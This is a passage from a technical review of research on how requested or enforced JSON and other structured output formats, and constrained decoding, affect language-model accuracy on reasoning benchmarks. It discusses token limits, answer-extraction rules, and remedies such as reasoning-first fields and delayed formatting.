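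Requiring a format often helped on classification tasks. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose a patient's disease from 49 options, its accuracy was 41.6% in free text, 60.3% when the prompt requested JSON, and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format prevents selection mistakes by restricting the possible answers. A format might help in the same way on CommonsenseQA, which is also multiple choice, but they did not test it.

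Will Kurt replied in November 2024 with *Say What You Mean*, published by .txt, a company that sells software for constrained decoding. He objected that the prompts for free text and for JSON mode were too different to compare. One of the JSON-mode prompts told Llama 3 8B only that it "must use the tool". It didn't mention JSON or name the fields, so the model had no information about what the software would force it to write.

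Kurt wrote a new prompt that showed the schema and a worked example, and ran Llama 3 8B again.

| Task | Without enforced structure | With enforced structure |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Joining last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

The gains Kurt reports are too small to support the conclusion that enforced structure improves performance. The last-letter test has only 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a 1-point difference could be chance even on all of GSM8K. But the results show that the very low scores Tam and colleagues measured for Llama 3 8B in JSON mode, such as 7.6% on last letters, were avoidable.

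Both last-letter scores in the table come from the JSON prompt, so they measure the effect of constrained decoding, not the effect of asking for JSON. Kurt also tested enforced prose, which scored 68%. But the prompt for that test differed from the JSON prompt in more than the format, which is the same problem Kurt had found in the original study.

### No effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, made the prompts comparable by converting one template into each format. They requested reasoning and an answer in every version. They tested GPT-4o on eight tasks in free text, JSON, XML and YAML, with several wordings of the instructions. For each wording, they applied McNemar's test to the paired answers, then combined the results. In their main experiments they only requested the format, so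 the results don't measure the effect of constrained decoding.

The researchers report no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are only 24 comparisons (eight tasks times three formats), each counted at both the 5% and 10% significance thresholds. On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 95.4% in free text, 95.1% in JSON, 95.8% in XML and 95.4% in YAML.

The five exceptions come from only three comparisons. JSON lowered accuracy on tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%. YAML raised accuracy on joining last letters from 94.0% to 97.7% and lowered it on a programming task from 83.1% to 79.1%, though that drop was significant only at the 10% level. In 24 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result at the 5% level and two or three at 10%. Yuan and colleagues found two at 5% and three at 10%, so even these exceptions may be due to chance.

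A difference can be real even when it isn't statistically significant. On a test about running computer systems, GPT-4o scored 25.0% in free text and 33.0% in JSON, and even this 8-point gap was not significant. The GSM8K result is more informative because the scores are nearly identical in all four formats. It shows that a capable model with a well-written prompt can reason in JSON about as well as in prose, at least on easy mathematics. It doesn't contradict the losses that Tam and colleagues found in weaker models with other prompts.

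### Ten models and four formats

Lee and colleagues (April 2026) made the most thorough attempt to separate the effect of the format instruction from that of the decoder. They tested six open models and four closed ones on MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and ZebraLogic (500 logic puzzles), with output in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The formats were simple, with one part for the reasoning and one for the answer.

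The researchers varied whether the prompt contained the format's rules, examples, or both, and ran each version with and without constrained decoding. They scored answers leniently. If the software could not parse an output, it searched for the answer in the text, and on MATH-500 a language model judged whether the answer was equivalent to the correct one.

The table shows the change from free text in percentage points, with reasoning traces switched off. The last two columns average over all three tasks and all four formats.

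| Model | MATH-500, free text | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced | All tasks and formats, requested | All tasks and formats, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | −6.8 | −12.7 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | −9.1 | −15.6 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | −4.7 | −3.9 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.5% | −6.3 | −9.8 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 67.4% | −11.9 | −22.8 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
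| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7% | −1.0 | −0.9 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.2% | −1.5 | +0.7 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.9% | −0.5 | +2.2 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.8% | +1.1 | +3.0 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.3% | +2.1 | +4.7 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Lee and colleagues compared formatted output with free text 144 times for the open models, covering six models, three tasks and four formats, each with and without enforcement. Accuracy was significantly worse with the format in 72 comparisons and significantly better in four. Chance would produce about seven significant results in total, so the format tax is real for these models. It was most consistent on MATH-500, where accuracy fell significantly in 40 of 48 comparisons. On the science questions, accuracy changed significantly in only seven of 48, partly because the test is small. No format was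 consistently the worst.

To separate the effect of the instructions from that of enforcement, the researchers put the format rules and examples in the prompt and switched constrained decoding on and off. The instructions alone lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. The effect was significant in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those it appeared even without constrained decoding.

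The decoder accounts for a larger share of the loss for JSON on MATH-500, the case that matters most for mathematics, than it does on average. Calculated from the table, the instruction caused an average loss of 6.6 points there, and enforcement added 4.3. For SmolLM3-3B, enforcement nearly doubled the loss, from 11.9 to 22.8 points. A better decoder might therefore remove a good part of the format tax on this task, although Lee and colleagues are right that it could not remove most of the tax overall.

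Invalid outputs don't explain the loss in accuracy. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Free text scored higher than both, at 61.5%. The scoring was lenient, so an output could break the required format and still count as correct.

The most likely explanation is that the format instruction changes how much the model writes. The formatted response was shorter than the free one in 71% of cases, and the median difference was 162 tokens. When required to use the format, models gave wrong answers to about a quarter of the questions they solved in free text. This share was lowest when the two responses were about equally long and exceeded 40% when their lengths differed most. Some of these answers would have changed even without the format, because the models answered each question only once per condition, with a setting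 that lets answers vary between runs. Still, the pattern fits the earlier evidence that models need written steps to solve mathematics problems. Describing the format in more detail and adding examples did not remove most of the loss.

Among the closed models, only the oldest, GPT-5 nano, clearly lost accuracy from the format instruction. The three newer ones did slightly better with a format on average, mainly because of the logic puzzles. GPT-5.4 nano gained 13.5 points on those puzzles when prompted for JSON. Lee and colleagues read a sample of the puzzles it had solved only with a format and found that its free responses had mostly failed because of genuine reasoning errors. The template therefore seems to have made the model work through the clues more reliably.

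GPT-5.4 nano had the worst result in the study. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 59.4 points when the software enforced XML, compared with 2.7 points when the prompt only requested it. Under enforcement, the model stopped doing the calculation and filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Its responses shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. Enforced JSON caused no such problem, and GPT-5 nano handled enforced XML well. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.4 nano's structured output mainly on JSON.

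Lee and colleagues also tried two ways of letting the model reason before it formats its answer. In the first, the model answers in free text and a second call puts the answer into the required format. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. On MATH-500, every open model scored between 1 point below and 3 points above its free-text score. The average gain is larger than the average loss from the required format, so the second call must do more than recover that loss. It may complete some unfinished answers or correct mistakes.

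The other method is to switch on the reasoning trace, which has no required format. This improved 43 combinations and worsened 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. Much of that gain comes from the extra reasoning, since the trace also raised Qwen3-32B's free-text accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.4% to 93.7%. A fairer comparison uses the trace for both formatted and free-text answers. In that comparison, the effect of a format on MATH-500 ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 1 for the open models.

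### A proof that masking can't lower accuracy

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues proved in *Constrained Decoding* that constrained decoding cannot lower accuracy if three conditions hold. The prompt and the written reasoning must be the same with and without the constraint, the format must allow the correct answer, and a correct answer in any other format must count as wrong.

The proof follows from the formula for masking. At each token of the correct answer, masking divides the token's probability by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens. For a correct answer of T tokens, this gives

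p_c(correct | x, R) = p(correct | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

No Z can be greater than 1, so the correct answer never becomes less likely, and it becomes more likely whenever the mask removes a competing token to which the model gave some probability. In the example with Grace and Alex, Z is 0.90 for the first token and 1 for the rest, so the probability of a readable, correct answer rises from 0.36 to 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.40. The mask also does no harm if the software always picks the most likely token, because a token that already ranked first still ranks first after its competitors are removed.

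The lenient reader in the example doesn't meet the proof's conditions, because it accepts responses that the mask blocks. It would have accepted 94.6% of the unmasked outputs, and masking reduced that to 40%.

It doesn't apply either when the schema changes the reasoning. The overall accuracy of a model that reasons before answering is

accuracy = Σ p(R | x) × p(correct | x, R)

where the sum runs over all the reasoning the model might write. The proof shows that masking the answer can't lower the second factor. But a schema that covers the whole response also changes the first factor, the probability that the model writes a given piece of reasoning.

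Suppose a model writes a full solution 80% of the time, with 95% accuracy, and a short one 20% of the time, with 40% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 84%. Now suppose a schema makes it write full solutions only 30% of the time, while masking raises accuracy by 2 points for both kinds of solution. Overall accuracy is then 0.3 × 0.97 + 0.7 × 0.42 = 58.5%, a drop of 25.5 points despite the gain from masking.

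Nguyen and colleagues say that constraints can help or hurt reasoning, because a schema can exclude both good and bad lines of thought. They tested one constraint by forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped on GSM8K and on harder problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on AIME by 6.6 points.

In their experiments, masking often helped because the software had been given information about the answer, which has little to do with JSON. For the last-letter task, they told the software that the answer must have exactly four letters. Llama 3 8B, which reasoned freely and then wrote its answer as JSON, scored 53.6% both without masking and with a mask that enforced only the JSON structure. It scored 71.0% when the mask also required four letters, which prevented slips such as writing "oya" after correctly listing the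 letters o, y, a and a.

### A loss of 25 points from enforcement

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, arXiv, November 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion to Lee and colleagues about where the loss arises. The book includes a test of three open models on 200 GSM8K questions, with five runs per condition and reasoning traces switched off.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
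|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +5.7 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1 8B, but by only 1.2 and 4.4 points for the other two models. Verma concludes that the loss comes from the decoder, not the request. The Llama-3.1 8B result is far too large to be chance, and it shows that enforcement can be the main problem for a particular model. But it is the only large loss in the table, and with 200 questions the smaller differences are uncertain. This is weak evidence that enforcement is usually the main problem, and Lee and colleagues tested more open models on more tasks.

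The proof by Nguyen and colleagues implies that, if the prompt was the same with and without enforcement, masking could have lowered accuracy only by blocking responses that the scoring would have accepted. Without enforcement, Llama-3.1 8B may have written its reasoning in prose and put a JSON object at the end, as Nguyen and colleagues saw some models do. A mask that requires the response to begin with a brace would prevent this. The model's score with enforcement also lies between the scores Sprague and colleagues measured for it with and without step-by-step reasoning, as one would expect if the mask had cut the reasoning short. Comparing the length of the responses with and without enforcement would be a simple check.

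Verma also tested how well models choose and fill in calls to software functions. Enforcing the schema made all of Qwen3-8B's calls valid, up from 84.5%, but raised the share that were correct only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1 8B's calls were already all valid, and enforcement left its accuracy unchanged at 55.5%. Enforcement had lowered this model's accuracy on word problems by 25 points, but it did no harm on function calling, which needs little written reasoning.

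### Strict and lenient reading of answers

The same outputs can receive very different scores depending on how the answer is extracted. Verma applied three extraction rules to one saved set of Qwen3-8B's responses to the GSM8K questions. Taking the last number in the response gave a score of 90.4%, and taking the number after the marker "####" gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign near the end, gave 54.6% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation. Loosening the rule can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

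In the 2024 dispute, the method used to extract answers affected scores more than most of the effects being debated. Kurt scored Llama 3 8B's saved free-text responses to one version of the last-letter task in three ways. Accuracy was 35% with a strict matching pattern, 57% with Claude 3 Haiku, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns. The strict pattern rejected answers such as "e-S-S-E", even though the letters were correct. Tam and colleagues report similar gaps on GSM8K, where Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 25.8% when the software looked for one exact closing sentence and 69.3% when Claude 3 Haiku extracted the answer.

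Strict answer parsing can make a format look better or worse, depending on which outputs it rejects. If it rejects correct free-text answers, the format appears to help. An earlier test, .txt's *Structured Generation Improves LLM performance*, found that enforced structure raised the GSM8K scores of all eight models tested. The software used a fixed pattern to extract answers from the free-text baseline, so part of the gain may come from correct answers that the pattern missed.

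The format tax appears larger than it is if a strict scorer rejects correct answers in JSON. Lee and colleagues found an average loss of 10.1 points on MATH-500 when they scored answers with fixed rules, but 6.6 points when they used a language model as the judge, so about a third of the apparent loss came from the scoring. The fixed rules had marked answers such as "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" as wrong because the reference answer was "3,5,7". The judge overturned 3.3% of the verdicts for free text, 4.4% for JSON and 10.5% for Markdown.

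On GSM8K, Nguyen and colleagues counted a response as correct only if it followed the required format exactly.

| Model | Readable JSON without enforcement | Accuracy without enforcement | Accuracy with enforcement | Free reasoning, then an enforced JSON answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 58.7% | 42.1% | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 56.7% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
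| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.2% | 91.2% | 91.9% | 93.9% |

In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% when the prompt requested JSON without enforcing it. Tam and colleagues also asked the model for JSON on the same benchmark, and it scored 84.2%. The gap is probably due mainly to how the answers were extracted, since Tam and colleagues used a language model to find them. Nguyen and colleagues report that many of their unreadable responses contained a JSON object inside a Markdown code block or after a passage of prose. They count these responses as failures because neither the prompt nor the schema allows them, although a few lines of code could recover the answer.

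When the schema was enforced, almost all outputs became readable and the large apparent loss in accuracy disappeared. The schema also required the answer to be a whole number, which turned answers like "28.00" into "28" and contributed to the gain. Reasoning inside JSON then scored between 0 and 6 points lower than reasoning freely and formatting only the answer. That gap is a better estimate of how much the format reduced these models' accuracy on GSM8K than the much larger differences without enforcement.

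The scoring method can reverse a conclusion about constrained decoding, as a rough calculation with Lee and colleagues' averages shows. Under their lenient scoring, enforcing the format lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 55.7%. If every invalid output counted as wrong, and valid and invalid outputs were equally likely to contain the right answer, accuracy would be the share of valid outputs multiplied by the lenient accuracy. That is about 32% without enforcement (0.557 × 57.3%) and about 51% with it (0.922 × 55.7%), a gain of 19 points.

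## When is the loss from a format large, and what recovers it?

The largest losses occur when a format leaves the model no room to reason, or when a long schema uses up the output limit before the model reaches its answer. One older model lost 28 points with a long schema without reaching the limit, and the cause is unclear. In most tests, letting the model reason before it fills in the format recovers most of the lost accuracy. Sometimes a shorter schema does too.

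### The same content in prose and in JSON

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) compared three prompts. The chain-of-thought prompt is a single short instruction. The JSON prompt is 1,774 characters long and has 25 fields, including the known values, an overall strategy, the operations in order, seven details for each step, a check of the result and, last, the answer. The JSON output therefore includes a plan as well as a solution. The third prompt requests much the same content in ordinary prose, so the gap between prose and JSON measures the effect of the format, and the gap between chain-of-thought and prose measures the effect of the extra content.

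The tests used 100 problems from GSM8K and 100 from the hardest of MATH's five levels. Nothing enforced the JSON format. Most of the MATH scores are averages of three runs.

| Model | GSM8K, chain-of-thought → JSON | Hardest MATH, chain-of-thought | Hardest MATH, prose | Hardest MATH, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.0 → 95.0 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.0 → 96.0 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
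| GPT-4o | 90.0 → 92.0 | 56.2 | – | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 → 91.0 | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

On GSM8K, JSON changed accuracy by at most 4 points, which could be chance with 100 problems. On the hardest MATH problems, Haiku lost 36.2 points and GPT-4o mini lost 28.0, while Sonnet's score hardly changed. The extra content alone lowered Haiku's and GPT-4o mini's scores by 8 to 9 points, and putting it in JSON lowered them by another 28.2 and 19.3 points respectively. XML had a similar effect.

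Fan's explanation is that keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks competes with reasoning, so a format hurts models with little spare capacity. Results on the other three benchmarks partly fit this. JSON lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 24 points on tracking shuffled objects, 19 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 8 on logical deduction, but it didn't lower Sonnet's on any of them. However, on the hardest MATH problems, only Haiku's accuracy collapsed with a format, even though Haiku and Sonnet are equally accurate without one. Haiku also gained 15 points from JSON on law questions and lost 13 on physics, so a general shortage of capacity doesn't explain its results well.

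Sonnet's stability is less certain than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the long-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service and keeps the original score. Even if that is right, anyone who uses the changed service with the long schema would still lose accuracy because of the format.

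Fan's study used 100 problems, so the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 5 points, far smaller than the losses of 28 and 36 points. Most of the differences on the other benchmarks come from single runs, so they deserve less weight.

### Responses that stop before the answer

Most of Haiku's loss came from a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. Fan raised the limit and repeated the test on the hardest MATH problems.

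| Condition | Token limit | Responses that reached the limit | Haiku's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| Long JSON schema | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| Long JSON schema | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| Long JSON schema | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

At the lowest limit, Haiku left 49 responses unfinished, and 45 of them counted as wrong. It got about 47 problems wrong in total, so nearly all its errors were unfinished responses. The 4.7-point loss that remained at the highest limit could be due to chance.

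Fan reports that the software extracted an answer from every response, but when it could not read the JSON, it took the last number in the text. In an unfinished solution, that number is usually an intermediate result. The same problem affects Fan's error analysis, which attributes 20 of the 35 answers that Haiku lost with JSON to missing reasoning. Many of those 20 were probably solutions that the limit had interrupted.

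The limit also helps explain why Haiku and Sonnet differ. On the 77 problems that both solved with chain-of-thought, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. A long schema makes both models' outputs longer, but Haiku reaches the limit first.

GPT-4o mini, by contrast, never reached the token limit, and raising the limit to 8,192 changed its accuracy only from 34% to 36%. It also wrote more with the long schema than without it, a median of 852 tokens compared with 752, so it didn't simply reason less. The choice of fields may be part of the problem, though Fan did not test this. Fields for known values, units and a numerical result for each step suit a school word problem, but a competition problem may need an algebraic argument that fits none of them. The prose prompt has the same headings but leaves the model freer to depart from them.

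Token limits can distort any comparison of formats. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K in free text and varied only the token limit. Accuracy was 0.08% with 8 tokens, 51.6% with 256, 92.0% with 512 and 93.2% with 1,024. In Verma's first comparison of free text with JSON, the model scored only 27.2% in free text because its reasoning trace was on and used up the available tokens. A reader who didn't know that the model usually scores about 92% could have concluded that JSON greatly improves reasoning.

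### Why another study found no loss for Haiku

Lee and colleagues tested the same Haiku model on MATH-500, and its accuracy rose slightly when they asked for JSON in the prompt. The two tests differ in at least three ways that matter.

| | Fan | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 100 from the hardest level of MATH | 500 from all levels |
| Fields in the JSON | 25 | 2, for the reasoning and the answer |
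| Token limit | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Accuracy without a format | 88.7% | 91.8% |
| Change when the prompt requests JSON | −36.2 points | +1.1 points |

Harder problems need longer solutions, so a token limit does more harm on them. But difficulty alone can't explain the gap, because Haiku does almost as well on Fan's problems when it answers freely. Raising the limit recovered 31.5 points, so the limit does matter.

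A shorter schema has an equally large effect. Fan tested three schemas on the same MATH problems. The short one has fields for the reasoning and the answer, almost identical to Lee and colleagues' format. The medium one has fields for an approach, a list of steps and an answer.

| Model | Chain-of-thought | Short schema | Medium schema | Long schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
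| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

With the short schema, no model lost more than a point, so the two studies agree where their conditions are similar. The schemas differ in the number of fields, the nesting and the length of the prompt, so the table doesn't show which of these causes the loss. Still, the result is a good reason for someone who needs a plan in JSON to include only the fields that the software will use.

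### Formats with no room to reason

A schema can also be too short. Fan's prompt for an object containing only an answer reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on the same problems from 56.3% to 17.0%. The other three models lost at most 5.3 points, and Haiku scored 89.7%. A direct answer is unlikely to be that accurate on such hard problems, so these models may have written out their reasoning before the object despite the instruction.

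Function calling can have the same effect. The model supplies the inputs for a software function, such as one that submits an answer, and some providers let the developer force the model to make a call. Fan compared forced calls with other settings on GPT-4o mini.

| Condition | Accuracy on hardest MATH | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, with no fixed schema | 51% | 436 |
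| Long schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

When the call was compulsory, GPT-4o mini wrote no text before it and scored 10% on the hardest level of MATH. That is about what one would expect from a model that barely reasons, since Sprague and colleagues measured 24.3% for its direct answers across all levels. When the call was optional, GPT-4o mini used it for 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o also scored 57%, and it both wrote text and made the call in 70 of its 100 responses. The harm therefore comes from losing the text before the call. Haiku, which can write text before a call through Anthropic's interface, scored 88%.

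### A small loss for a stronger model

Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 AIME problems. It solved 128 with chain-of-thought and 121 with JSON, a loss of 5.3 percentage points. It solved ten problems only with chain-of-thought and three only with JSON, which gives a McNemar statistic of (10 − 3)² / 13 = 3.77, just below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With the reasoning trace on, JSON accuracy rose from 91.0% to 94.7%.

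On 198 graduate-level science questions, Opus lost 4.0 points, which could also be chance. Together, the two results are statistically significant (p = 0.024), but Fan combined them only after seeing them. Adding a third set of 500 very hard problems, on which JSON made almost no difference, raises the p-value to 0.17. This is weak evidence that strong models still lose accuracy to the format on problems near their limit. If the loss on AIME is real, though, JSON more than doubled the number of errors, from 5 to 12.

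### Valid output with a wrong answer

Software that checks only whether it can read an output may miss a loss of accuracy. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three small models (0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters) on simple generated tasks, such as two-step arithmetic and tracking an object as it changes hands. One condition requested JSON in the prompt, and the other enforced a schema with only an answer field.

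| Measure | JSON requested | Answer-only schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answers, readable or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answers that software could use | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid outputs with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcement made every output readable but lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. For a program that can use only valid outputs, the loss was just 1 point. More seriously, the parser could no longer detect most failures. A program can retry after invalid JSON, but a valid object with the wrong number in it won't trigger a retry.

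The largest loss was in arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. Much of this drop probably came from answering directly, because the schema had no field for intermediate results. The effect also depended on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 20 points across the tasks, while SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate. The accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

Ray's most striking result comes from a calendar task in which Qwen2.5-1.5B turned requests into function calls. It made the right call for 91.5% of 200 requests when the prompt asked for JSON, and for 48.0% when the software enforced the schema. Every output was valid in both conditions. Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

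This result is hard to reconcile with how masking works. If every output is already valid, a mask that blocks only invalid tokens has almost nothing to block, and the October 2026 proof by Nguyen and colleagues implies that it should do no harm. The enforced grammar may have been stricter than the validity check, for example about spaces or field order, or the two conditions may have differed in some other way. Ray also found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which program ran the model. The calendar result is therefore weak evidence that enforcing a schema generally halves accuracy, though it is a good reason to test a particular setup.

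In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that take orders, enforcing a schema changed the share of correct orders by only −1.7 to +4.3 points across four models. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, still got about 69% of the orders wrong. A schema can ensure that a quantity is a whole number, but not that it is the quantity the customer wanted. Similarly, a plan can list its steps as the schema requires and still not solve the problem.

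### Putting the reasoning before the answer

The simplest remedy is to include a reasoning field and put it before the answer. For the problem about Grace and Alex, the prompt could be:

```
Grace weighs 125 pounds. Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times
as much. How many pounds do they weigh together?

Return one JSON object with two fields, in this order:
"reasoning": the worked solution
"answer": a number
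```

A correct response would be:

```
{"reasoning": "Alex weighs 4 × 125 − 2 = 498. 125 + 498 = 623.",
 "answer": 623}
```

A model that fills in the answer field first is in effect answering directly, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in one of Tam and colleagues' JSON-mode tests. Field order has no meaning in the JSON standard, so developers need to check that their software preserves the order they chose. A program that sorts fields alphabetically, for example, would put "answer" before "reasoning". Diffusion language models may be less sensitive to the order. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tests them with two prompts that differ mainly in whether the reasoning or the answer comes first.

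In a smaller experiment by Ray with four small models, accuracy was 26.8% with an answer-only schema and 36.5% with an added reasoning field. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 17.0% to 58.7%. The main drawback is the extra tokens for the reasoning. Enforcing the JSON also adds a little time, a slowdown by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 in Verma's measurements on a current system. Adding a reasoning field doesn't always recover all the lost accuracy. The open models in Lee and colleagues' study lost accuracy on mathematics even with this two-field format.

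### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The model can also solve the problem in free text before it sees any schema:

1. The first prompt contains only the problem about Grace and Alex. The model writes out its solution and ends with 623 pounds.
2. The second prompt contains the problem, that solution and the required format. The model writes `{"answer": 623}`.

This recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on MATH-500 for the open models in Lee and colleagues' study. But it requires a second call, which makes the user wait longer and roughly doubles the number of tokens.

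Fan tried a version that uses less compute, in which the model writes the solution and then the JSON in a single response. The table gives accuracy on the hardest MATH problems, with the medium schema from the earlier test for comparison.

| Model | Chain-of-thought | Long schema | Solution first, then JSON | Medium schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% | 86.0% |
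| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% | 47.1% |

Fan credits the recovery to the delay. But the JSON in the delayed version is also much shorter than the long schema and resembles the medium one. Haiku did at least as well with the medium schema and no delay, so the shorter format could account for its whole recovery. GPT-4o mini scored almost 10 points higher with the delayed version than with the medium schema, which suggests that the delay itself helped. Fan ran the two tests separately, so small differences between them mean little.

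In Ray's smaller experiment, reasoning first and formatting afterwards scored 40.7%, about 4 points more than putting the reasoning in a field inside the JSON. Ray also reports that delayed formatting kept the full 91.5% on the calendar task, but a program did that formatting by rewriting the existing outputs, so the score could not have changed.

The second call can introduce mistakes. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that a model used for formatting sometimes added phrases to a correct diagnosis that made it harder to read. It could also turn a wrong answer into a correct one by removing hyphens between letters, which makes the first model look better than it is. In the October study, constrained decoding in the second call raised accuracy on joining last letters by 2.8 to 5.8 points for six Qwen models, even though the answer was plain text.

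Software that needs a plan in JSON could use the same approach. The model would write a free-form plan, a second call would convert it to JSON for the software, and the model would solve the problem with the free-form plan in its context. None of these experiments tested this.

### Switching on the constraints at the end

*Thinking Before Constraining* gets the benefit of a second step without a second call. The software lets the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then applies the mask. The best trigger was the special token that normally ends the model's response. For example, when the model has written that Grace and Alex weigh 623 pounds together and is about to stop, the software makes it continue with `{"final_answer": "623"}`.

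The table shows accuracy on GSM8K without solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | JSON throughout | Second call for formatting | Trigger: opening brace or end | Trigger: end only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.9% | 73.7% | 59.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.2% | 89.8% | 79.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.7% | 92.1% | 61.9% | 93.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 46.7% | 81.8% | 69.0% | 83.0% |

The size of the loss depends heavily on what triggers the mask. When an opening brace could also switch it on, Qwen3.5-9B lost 31.5 points, because the mask often interrupted its reasoning. This did little harm on classification tasks, probably because they involve little mathematical notation, where braces are common.

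With the end token as the only trigger, these four models scored 2.6 to 36.3 points higher than they did with JSON throughout. On the task of joining the last letters of words, though, Qwen3-8B scored higher with JSON throughout (78.4%) than with the trigger (74.0%).

Nguyen and colleagues also report gains of up to 27% over free text. The free-text baseline counted an answer only if it followed a fixed phrase such as "answer is:", and their method recovered correct answers that this rule had missed. The gains don't show better reasoning, since the text before the trigger was the same in both conditions.

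The method adds only 5 to 20 tokens, but the developer must be able to control how the software picks tokens, which many commercial services don't allow. The model can also miscopy its answer into the JSON. In one case the reasoning ended with $52,500 but the JSON contained "52", possibly because the mask blocked the comma and the model couldn't finish the number. The reasoning was already wrong, but the same error could spoil a correct answer.

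### Grammars with room for reasoning

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) explain in *CRANE* why, in theory, the answer needs free text before it. A grammar defines which outputs are valid. If it allows only a fixed list of outputs, such as "yes" and "no", the model can write only a limited number of tokens, however long the question is. They prove that a transformer can then solve only problems in TC0, as when it answers directly. In theory, this limit disappears if the grammar also allows enough reasoning before the answer, even with the mask still in place.

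CRANE, their method, switches the mask on and off as the model writes. The model marks each formula with double angle brackets, and the mask applies only inside them. If g stands for Grace's weight, the model could write:

```
Alex weighs <<4*g - 2>> pounds, so together they weigh <<5*g - 2>> pounds.
```

The mask ensures that each formula is well formed and uses only variables from the problem. The words around the formulas remain free.

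The researchers tested nine models on a version of GSM-Symbolic in which the answer is a formula.

| Model | Grammar throughout | Chain-of-thought, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 38% | 43% | 46% |

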